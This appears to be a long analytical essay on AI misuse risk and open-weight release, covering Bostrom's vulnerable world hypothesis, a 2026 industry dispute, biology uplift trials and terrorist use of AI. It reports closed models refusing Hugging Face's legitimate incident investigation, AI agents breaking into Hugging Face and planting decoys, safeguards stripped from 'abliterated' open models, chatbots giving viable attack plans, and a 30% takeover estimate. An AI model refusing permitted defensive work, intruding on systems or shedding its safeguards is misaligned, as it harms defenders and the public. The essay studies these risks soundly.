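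His main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical world in which anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with just a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or collected all the glass, and hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, countries have no reliable way to solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's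 motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Greater destructiveness can make up for a weapon being harder to make, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could spend that year making a disease that killed billions after a single release. He names Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda as groups that sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them.

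A simple formula shows why a small minority can be enough. If each of N potential attackers has a chance p of a catastrophic success in any year, and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table uses p = 0.0001, one chance in ten thousand. It is an illustrative number, not an estimate.

| Attacks that defences stop | 1,000 attackers | 10,000 attackers | 100,000 attackers |
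|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 9 in 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Defences that stop nine attacks in ten would be a great success against most crimes, but here they would still leave a more than even chance of catastrophe each year, down from near certainty. If the number of attackers grows tenfold, the share of attacks that get through has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same. Even a yearly risk of 1% adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

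A group of 100,000 people is about one in 83,000 of those alive, so Altman would be right that nearly everybody is decent, but the catastrophe would still happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that no punishment would deter. That would be at least 8,300 people today, though most of them lack any means of mass killing. If an AI gave each of them the one-in-ten-thousand chance from the table, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be about 56%.

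Better mental health care or less extremism, for example, might reduce the number of such people. In the formula, going from 1,000 attackers to 500 would roughly halve the risk, but going from 100,000 to 50,000 would leave it above 99%. Because nobody knows in advance how destructive a black ball would be, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

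The calculation depends on numbers that nobody has. Bostrom calls his vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He had not yet seen anyone present a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, hacking or any of the other usual examples. He also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, as lawyers warn that hard cases make bad law.

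History supports part of his objection. If the yearly risk had been 9.5% for the last 30 years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been only about 5%. The true risk was therefore probably well below the table's first figure, because there were few capable attackers, or each had very little chance of success, or both. But the past can't show whether a new technology will change the number of capable attackers or their chance of success.

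The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. A failed plot may reveal its method to the police, who can then stop similar plots. But attackers can share a method that works, and a defence that fails once may fail against everyone who uses it.

If the hypothesis is true, equal access to AI doesn't protect us, because the defenders' good intentions don't stop the one attack that gets through. Bostrom considers a much more drastic defence, in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an official to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 a person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He says the dangers of such a system are serious but mostly sets them aside. A government able to watch everybody would have the kind of concentrated power that supporters of open models fear.

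### The exchange of July 2026

The argument about defenders became a public dispute among AI companies in the summer of 2026, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, first appeared with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft guided its creation and that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI and Google later did, although they sell mostly closed models.

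Much of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership. Its signatories start from open-source software, which supports most of the internet, and argue that open models can likewise let start-ups, universities and hospitals build on advanced AI without depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them on release. They then give their case for defenders:

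- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond.
- Open models let many teams look for weaknesses and repair them, including weaknesses in the models themselves.
- Closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. Someone can break into them or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't see.
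- If a few companies hold all the advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure for everyone who relies on it.

The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members call open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports, Nvidia argued that defenders who can't inspect and run AI on their own computers lose time when speed matters most. Nvidia also said the world needed both closed and open models.

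Amodei answered the same day, 27 July, in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", and that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because these are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, a risk he thought hardly depended on whether anyone published the weights. His second worry was misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks, together with AI that its makers had failed to align. He thought open models might well be more dangerous than closed ones in these respects.

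Instead of a ban, he proposed that governments keep China from getting powerful chips and the equipment to make them, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He said the tests would have to be worldwide to be effective, and thought China might agree to them because biological weapons threaten it too.

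Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". For example, he argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. He wanted rigorous tests before release to settle such questions.

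The two sides were partly arguing about different dangers. The letter's case for defenders concerns computers and does not mention biological weapons, while Amodei's example comes from biology. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, both could be right about their own examples, since a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day. But an open model released to improve computer security also gives people its biological knowledge, unless the developer can leave that out. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open models safer.

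His own proposal also has a gap. Testers can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack, but they can't learn from the model how fast hospitals, software makers and governments can respond, and the balance depends on both. The same model could be safe to release in a country with good DNA screening and dangerous in one without it.

Money may explain some of the disagreement. Axios notes that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. But OpenAI signed the letter, so a company's business doesn't fully predict its position.

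### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

Both sides could point to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had become public eight days before the letter. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sorted the company's security alerts first flagged the intrusion. Investigators then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. The investigators' agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

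The investigators first tried leading closed models. They had to submit the attackers' actual commands and malicious code for analysis, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies first spoke.

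The case supports the letter's claim that defenders need capable models they can rely on. Hugging Face had access to closed models that were capable enough, but their safeguards hindered it, while the attacking agents had no such restriction. A ban on Chinese open models might have taken away the tool it ended up using. The company advises others to choose and check in advance a model they can run themselves.

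But the AI helped mostly after the break-in. By the time the company understood what had happened, the intruders had spent a weekend moving through several of its clusters. The episode also doesn't show what attackers could do with GLM-5.2, and a model that will examine malicious code for anyone is useful to them as well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face's own site lists more than 8,000 models under the search word "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. Hugging Face hosts open models and signed the letter, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing what it had learned to the providers.

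A closed developer could remove much of the difficulty by checking in advance who does security work and relaxing the safeguards for those people.

### Giving defenders the model first

Under defenders-first access, the developer goes further and first gives a new capability to people who protect systems or other people, and only later makes it generally available. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak apply this idea to computer security. It borrows from an old custom in that field, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it.

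In the flaw-finding model, a head start could spare defenders the period when they are most exposed, but only if it is long enough. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, if both sides get the new AI together and improve at the same rate, the attacker can use 25 flaws at the worst point. If defenders instead get the AI first and close 90 flaws while the attacker can still find only 10, the attacker can use one. When the attacker later gets the same AI and finds 90, it can use nine, as many as before anybody had AI, and the number never reaches 25. But if the attacker catches up when defenders have closed only 50 flaws, and both sides can find 50, the attacker can use 25, so the head start has only delayed the worst point.

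An early attempt at something similar ran into this problem. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use them to produce fake news and fake reviews, and released the model in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of the students also objected that the delay of several months was far longer than the month or so usual for a software flaw. Copying a leading model now takes far more computing power than two students could buy, so a head start today should depend more on how soon other companies catch up and on whether anyone steals the weights.

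If open models are six months to a year behind, defenders may have time to repair a browser, but perhaps not a water plant's ageing software. Each stronger model may also find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders would need a new head start every time. A year is also a short time to develop defences in biology. Bostrom argues that we should develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones or, if we can't, keep the gap between them as small as possible. He adds that this doesn't solve the problem when protection is much harder to develop than the destructive technology, which may be true of an engineered disease.

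The developer also has to decide whom to trust with access. Large software makers are an obvious choice because one repair by them protects millions of customers. A hospital with two technicians, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a power company in a poor country may need help more but be much less likely to get it. Hugging Face is well known and has skilled engineers, yet the closed models it first tried still treated its investigators as possible attackers. Including more defenders reduces this unfairness, but access might leak from each added organisation, as weapons leaked from approved groups to Islamic State. A private company that chooses the recipients also decides whose systems stay exposed for longer, including those of its competitors and foreign governments.

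## How much do malicious actors gain from advanced AI?

If access to a model leaks to an attacker, the damage depends on the uplift, which is how much more harm he can do with the model than without it. Uplift is written u in the formula for the harm a supplier adds. It is zero if he gets only information he could have read in a library, but it might be large if he can use the model to find his mistakes and learn how to correct them.

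### More harm than with what?

People who disagree about uplift have often compared AI with different things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and how. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
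2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve.

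In the formula, u comes from comparing the risk with and without open models, and d comes from looking at the old and new defences. The analyst can also compare an open release with a closed one instead of with no AI, in which case the open model adds less risk if the closed model's safeguards are easy to get round.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and nobody had shown that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models made it much easier for an unskilled person to produce pictures of a particular victim, the developers of closed models could block such requests, and people had already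 been harmed.

They also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. By this they meant that none of the six showed by itself that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong. They concluded in February 2024 that the overall evidence was insufficient, not that the risk was small. They acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

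The verdict on software flaws has become outdated fastest. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that models at the level of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol are "very superhumanly good" at persistent cyberattacks and at finding flaws. Those models are closed, but he thought an open one might match them by around Christmas 2026. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools for finding flaws. An open model of that strength would test that assumption.

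The evidence on biology has changed too, though less clearly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, a year later, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results are a good reason for precautions, but they don't show how much the models help.

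### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much AI helps novices with biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, into a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

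The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. One of the study's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but neither had authority over the design.

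The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

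The interval is wide because very few participants finished. The trial was designed for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial found no significant difference, but that is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. By that second estimate, if 50 in every 1,000 novices would succeed without AI, about 66 would succeed with it, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 118. The researchers chose this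 analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

The participants' partial progress also suggests a modest benefit from AI. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often proposed the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

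The trial provides only limited evidence about an attacker with a newer model. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Many participants also used AI poorly. 40% of those who had it never uploaded a picture, though people may get better at using AI with practice. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

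The trial was also easier than a real plot because the participants had a laboratory, the materials and no reason to hide, and could do the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Even with AI, a terrorist would have to find a laboratory and materials, avoid detection and carry out the whole project. The trial didn't test how much AI would help with this.

### Better answers than experiments

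The same generation of models helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had at most half an hour for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice could have got more out of the same AI.

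The safeguards did little to slow the participants down. Nearly 90% of them reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work, and that its size may depend on the user's existing expertise. The review also cites work showing that current frontier models can give accurate guidance for a laboratory procedure with a dangerous virus. But accurate guidance isn't enough if the user can't carry out the steps or doesn't notice when one has gone wrong.

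A plot needs both a sound plan and successful laboratory work, so gains in the two multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, so its chance of success is 1%. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and the second to 6.6%, the chance of success becomes 5.3%. The group is now about five times as likely to succeed, although AI helped it only a little in the laboratory. But even a perfect plan could not raise its chance above 6.6%, so anything that keeps laboratory work difficult also limits how much AI can add.

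### What attackers have done with AI

The clearest recorded cases of malicious AI use so far involve states and organised groups. Trials with novices can't show who misuses AI, because the participants have no wish to harm anyone.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the "first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign". An AI system ran much of the operation, whereas earlier attackers had mostly asked AI for advice. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that other companies' security analyses also find criminals and state-associated groups using AI in their cyber operations.

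Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud and surveillance to weapons development. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, one account linked to Iran used Claude to recommend targets among American naval forces. Chinese accounts aligned with a city's security service used it to profile activists overseas. Anthropic said some of these operations used AI in place of a team of engineers, a clear gain for an agency that can't hire enough of them.

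None of the users had access to Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except in one case of illicit distillation. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

Five of the cases involved working scientists whose research could support biological weapons. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that Anthropic suspected each scientist of having links to the government or armed forces of a country barred from its services, or of deliberately hiding their identity and location. In the most detailed case, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. Anthropic thought the project was meant to make the virus more harmful, though such research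 can also lead to a vaccine. The involvement of a military institute added to its suspicion.

Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that anyone had intended harm. It considers the cases evidence of what the models can do, but not evidence that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon. The users were also already biologists, whereas people usually worry about AI giving amateurs a biologist's abilities. AI might save biologists like these months of work, or it might give them little that their colleagues could not, and Anthropic's evidence doesn't show which is true.

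The best evidence on a terrorist group's use of AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews in 2025 and early 2026 with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to work out how to use captured weapons, make its bombs deadlier, plan new tactics, learn from failed attacks and avoid detection. A former commander said that AI's accuracy helped them avoid potentially deadly trial and error.

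These are former members' recollections, and they don't show how many more people the group killed because of AI. But the kind of gains they describe is believable, because each one helps a group do somewhat better what it already does. The article says no case has yet reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear. It also cites Anthropic research which found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a small number of highly trained people could do before. That makes larger gains possible in conventional attacks as well as biological ones.

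### Misuse that nobody records

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has observed that most known cases of misuse involve closed models. Attackers may prefer these models because they are more capable and need no equipment beyond a phone or laptop. But misuse of closed models could also be easier to detect. Anthropic, for example, can review its customers' conversations and publish what it finds. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the developer can't see how they use it, and the police may discover misuse only if they seize the machine.

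The interviews in Nigeria help to separate the two explanations because they don't depend on any company's records. The former fighters also named the major systems, so at least part of the pattern reflects what attackers used. Their choice of models may change as open models improve and closed ones refuse more. The number of known cases would then fall even if attackers had only moved to models that nobody monitors.

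### Will a model answer a terrorist?

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, has tested how models respond to people who say they are planning attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that testers in a pilot judged that almost a third of the answers gave meaningful uplift. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* described the full version, in which testers put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. In some of the requests, the supposed user said outright that he was a terrorist.

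Three in five models failed, but the standard was strict. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, no matter how many other requests it refused. It also failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing requests, with more serious subjects counting for more.

Open and closed models scored similarly in the form their developers released. But, as *Beyond the Binary* explains, people can remove the safeguards built into open weights. Every model altered this way failed the test. One of Meta's open models scored 97 in its original form and about 3 without its safeguards. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about the risk from an attacker who is willing to use an altered copy.

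According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism cautions that the test shows how a model responds, but not whether an attacker could make practical use of the answer. The answer might be wrong or easy to find elsewhere. By the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, such a test covers only part of the fourth step, since it doesn't compare an attacker who has the answer with one who has a search engine. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models.

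*Guardrails Under Test* argues that refusals are worth measuring because a model's ability sets the upper limit of the threat, while its readiness to comply determines how much of that ability an attacker gets. It adds that developers can test and improve refusals between releases. Treating ability and compliance separately makes sense for closed models. For open models, ability matters more, because the attacker can control how readily the model complies.

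In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, also tested whether chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. Homeland Security News Wire reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans. The developers of all four try to prevent this, so the safeguards on closed models have gaps too.

### How often terrorists succeed

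Most terrorists have shown little interest in complicated weapons. Guns, improvised bombs and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of recorded attacks in the last decade, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) summarises. These weapons are cheap and effective. Experimenting with something new takes scarce time and money and gives the police more opportunities to watch or infiltrate the group.

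*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel in May 2026, argues on similar grounds that many of the predicted threats are still hypothetical and based on worst-case speculation. The study itself, CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the areas it changes most. The former Boko Haram members' accounts fit this forecast well.

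Biological attacks are rare, and most of the known ones failed. The trial in Massachusetts suggests that one reason is the difficulty of the laboratory work. About 19 in 20 novices did not complete the central tasks, even with a free laboratory, eight weeks to practise and no risk of arrest.

If that difficulty has kept terrorists away from biology, past attacks are a poor guide to what they will do with a better model. The 80% figure describes typical terrorists, but the danger of a pandemic comes from the few who, like Aum Shinrikyo, want mass death and will go to great trouble to cause it.

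### The Belfer Center's predictions

Casper co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what would have caused it. The paper examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, outlines two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

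In his interview with Harvard Gazette, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. He said such an event will probably involve a cyber, biological or chemical attack, since developers and government institutes worry about these dangers most. He said it will also probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, and he considered both predictions fairly easy to make.

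The prediction about models depends on how well open and closed models can be protected against misuse. Casper thinks a closed developer can make misuse very difficult, though never impossible, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data and adding the usual refusals and monitoring. Developers of open models have far fewer reliable tools. The prediction would be wrong if the attacker had used a closed model with strong safeguards. It also implies that a closed developer who neglects its safeguards is a source of danger, as open developers are.

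Casper is confident that such an event will happen, because he thinks any harmful ability AI can have eventually spreads widely. He is much less sure when it will happen. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and expects a period of disruption in computer security. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, since researchers publish less on them and no major incident has occurred. However, he mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making toxic chemicals.

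His prediction could come true more easily than the word "terrorism" may suggest, because his definition includes a politically motivated cyberattack that cost a billion dollars and injured nobody. Such an attack seems considerably more likely in the next few years than an engineered pandemic, and it would be little evidence about whether a pandemic was coming.

### A pandemic risk of one in a thousand

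*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, considers open models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models would raise the chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", compared with a world in which nobody releases open models of that strength and closed models have good safeguards.

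Greenblatt puts expected deaths at about 100,000 a year. By his count Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, so an added risk of exactly 0.1% of a pandemic that deadly would mean 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the added risk has to be about 0.3%, or some of the pandemics have to be much worse than Covid-19. He does think a few extreme outcomes account for much of the danger, including the possibility that one widely reported attack inspires others.

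He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many terrorists are at least slightly competent in biology. In the earlier calculation with many attackers, just ten people, each with a one in ten thousand chance of causing a pandemic, would produce a yearly risk of 0.1%. A reader objected that terrorists rarely try to do as much damage as they could, even with simple means. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially but thought it hard to be confident that nobody would make a competent attempt.

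Greenblatt thought in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had perhaps a 35% chance of already being at the level he describes, if someone skilled got the most out of it. In the novice trial, Hong and colleagues gave participants o3 and Opus 4, which helped them only modestly. That result is a reason to lower his figure somewhat, but it doesn't contradict his estimate of the harm, which applies only once a model reaches that level.

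Greenblatt does not want people who worry about AI takeover to campaign against releasing such models. He expects open models to reduce the chance of losing control of much more powerful AI later, because they let outside researchers study how models work and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible futures, or about 1.7 billion people. A year of open release would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced this expected toll by even 0.006%.

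His conclusion rests on this arithmetic, which makes it fragile. Nobody can measure an effect of 0.006%, and if open release increased the danger of a takeover by the same fraction, it would double the expected deaths instead. Greenblatt mentions that open models could help outsiders make AI more capable. Another reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, and Greenblatt accepted that further releases might not matter.

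He doesn't recommend release either, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. If it had no effect on later AI, he would consider it harmful, because he values the lives lost at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year and doubts that open weights are worth that much to the economy. He thinks that leaving virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it at this level of AI ability. Both estimates are guesses, but they suggest that the harm from a release depends heavily on what other precautions a society has taken.

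### Would smaller attacks come first?

Scott Alexander argued for waiting, in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, because he expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A doubling might mean that somebody's anthrax letters kill two people instead of one. He thinks that once this happens, the government will panic and ban open models long before anyone can wipe out a town. He cites as precedents the reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face. In each case, he says, people had resisted preparing for the danger and then rushed to respond.

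Alexander treats hacking the same way. He thinks criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but that governments would act before the internet became unusable. Damage on that scale is close to what Casper defines as a major event. Casper and his co-authors hope to prevent the first such event, or at least to have the public discussion ready if they can't, while Alexander would accept it in order to find out whether defenders can cope.

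Alexander concedes one strong counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A simple model shows how much this matters. If attempts come at random, at an average rate of a per year, the chance that none comes in a period of T years is

e^(−aT).

Suppose, using invented rates, that attackers make one attempt a year and AI takes two years to get from the first level to the second. The chance of no warning is then 14%. If AI takes six months instead, the chance rises to 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it raised the rate to four a year, the chance of no warning in those six months would fall back to 14%. He adds that hacking will alarm people enough anyway. However, an attempt would serve as a warning only if investigators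 discovered that the attacker had used AI.

The warning also has to come early enough for a ban to help, because a government can stop the next release but can't recall the copies that people already have. Alexander's plan works if the model behind the first attack is only slightly dangerous and the far more dangerous one is still unreleased. If attackers take a year or two to learn what a model can do, the plan fails, because by then much stronger models may be on thousands of private computers.

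## If others are building it anyway, does withholding AI achieve anything?

Alexander's plan to wait for a first small attack assumes that a government can then stop the next dangerous release. Many people doubt that, because the next release may come from another country. They argue that if an American company withholds its weights, a Chinese company will publish a model about as good within months. Attackers would then get a capable model anyway, and hospitals, students and security teams would have gone without one in the meantime.

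Withholding a model could even make things worse if the substitute has weaker safeguards. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, found that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. An article in Just Security argues that closing down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow China. Governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford to rely on the best closed systems would build on Chinese models instead. In the formula from the beginning, r, the chance that attackers would have got an equivalent elsewhere, would then be close to 1, so releasing a model would add almost nothing to the harm.

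The objection combines two claims. One is that other powerful actors will have advanced AI, which is hard to deny when companies in two countries are already near the frontier. The other is that terrorists and criminals will therefore get it too. That doesn't follow, because a government can own a weapon for decades without any terrorist acquiring it.

### From a rival's laboratory to a terrorist

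Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained one from them. A government that gave a bomb away would lose control over where it was used and risk retaliation if the bomb were traced back. Terrorists are harder to deter than states, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting their capabilities. Withholding a model therefore does little to stop a hostile state that can build its own, and other countries have to deter that state instead. It may do much more to stop a terrorist group that can't build one.

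In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei ranked the danger from authoritarian governments above misuse. He fears that such a government would use its AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army for drones and its security ministry for surveillance. A terrorist could not download such a model, and a rule about open weights would not affect it. Amodei attaches no probabilities to this ranking. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is more likely than a lasting AI-powered dictatorship would reverse it and care much more about which models people can download.

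China may also decide to keep more of its AI at home. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that might limit the transfer of model weights abroad. President Xi Jinping had just reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. By October Beijing had proposed new controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thought Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply, but was not doing so. One government could stop most Chinese releases, which the objection treats as inevitable.

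The nuclear comparison has limits. Copied weights are harder to trace than a bomb, so a government that secretly gave a model to a friendly militia might expect to escape blame. Governments also give militias rifles and rockets much more readily than they would nuclear weapons, so their nuclear restraint is a better guide to how they would handle AI that could help kill millions than to how they would handle AI that improves a rocket.

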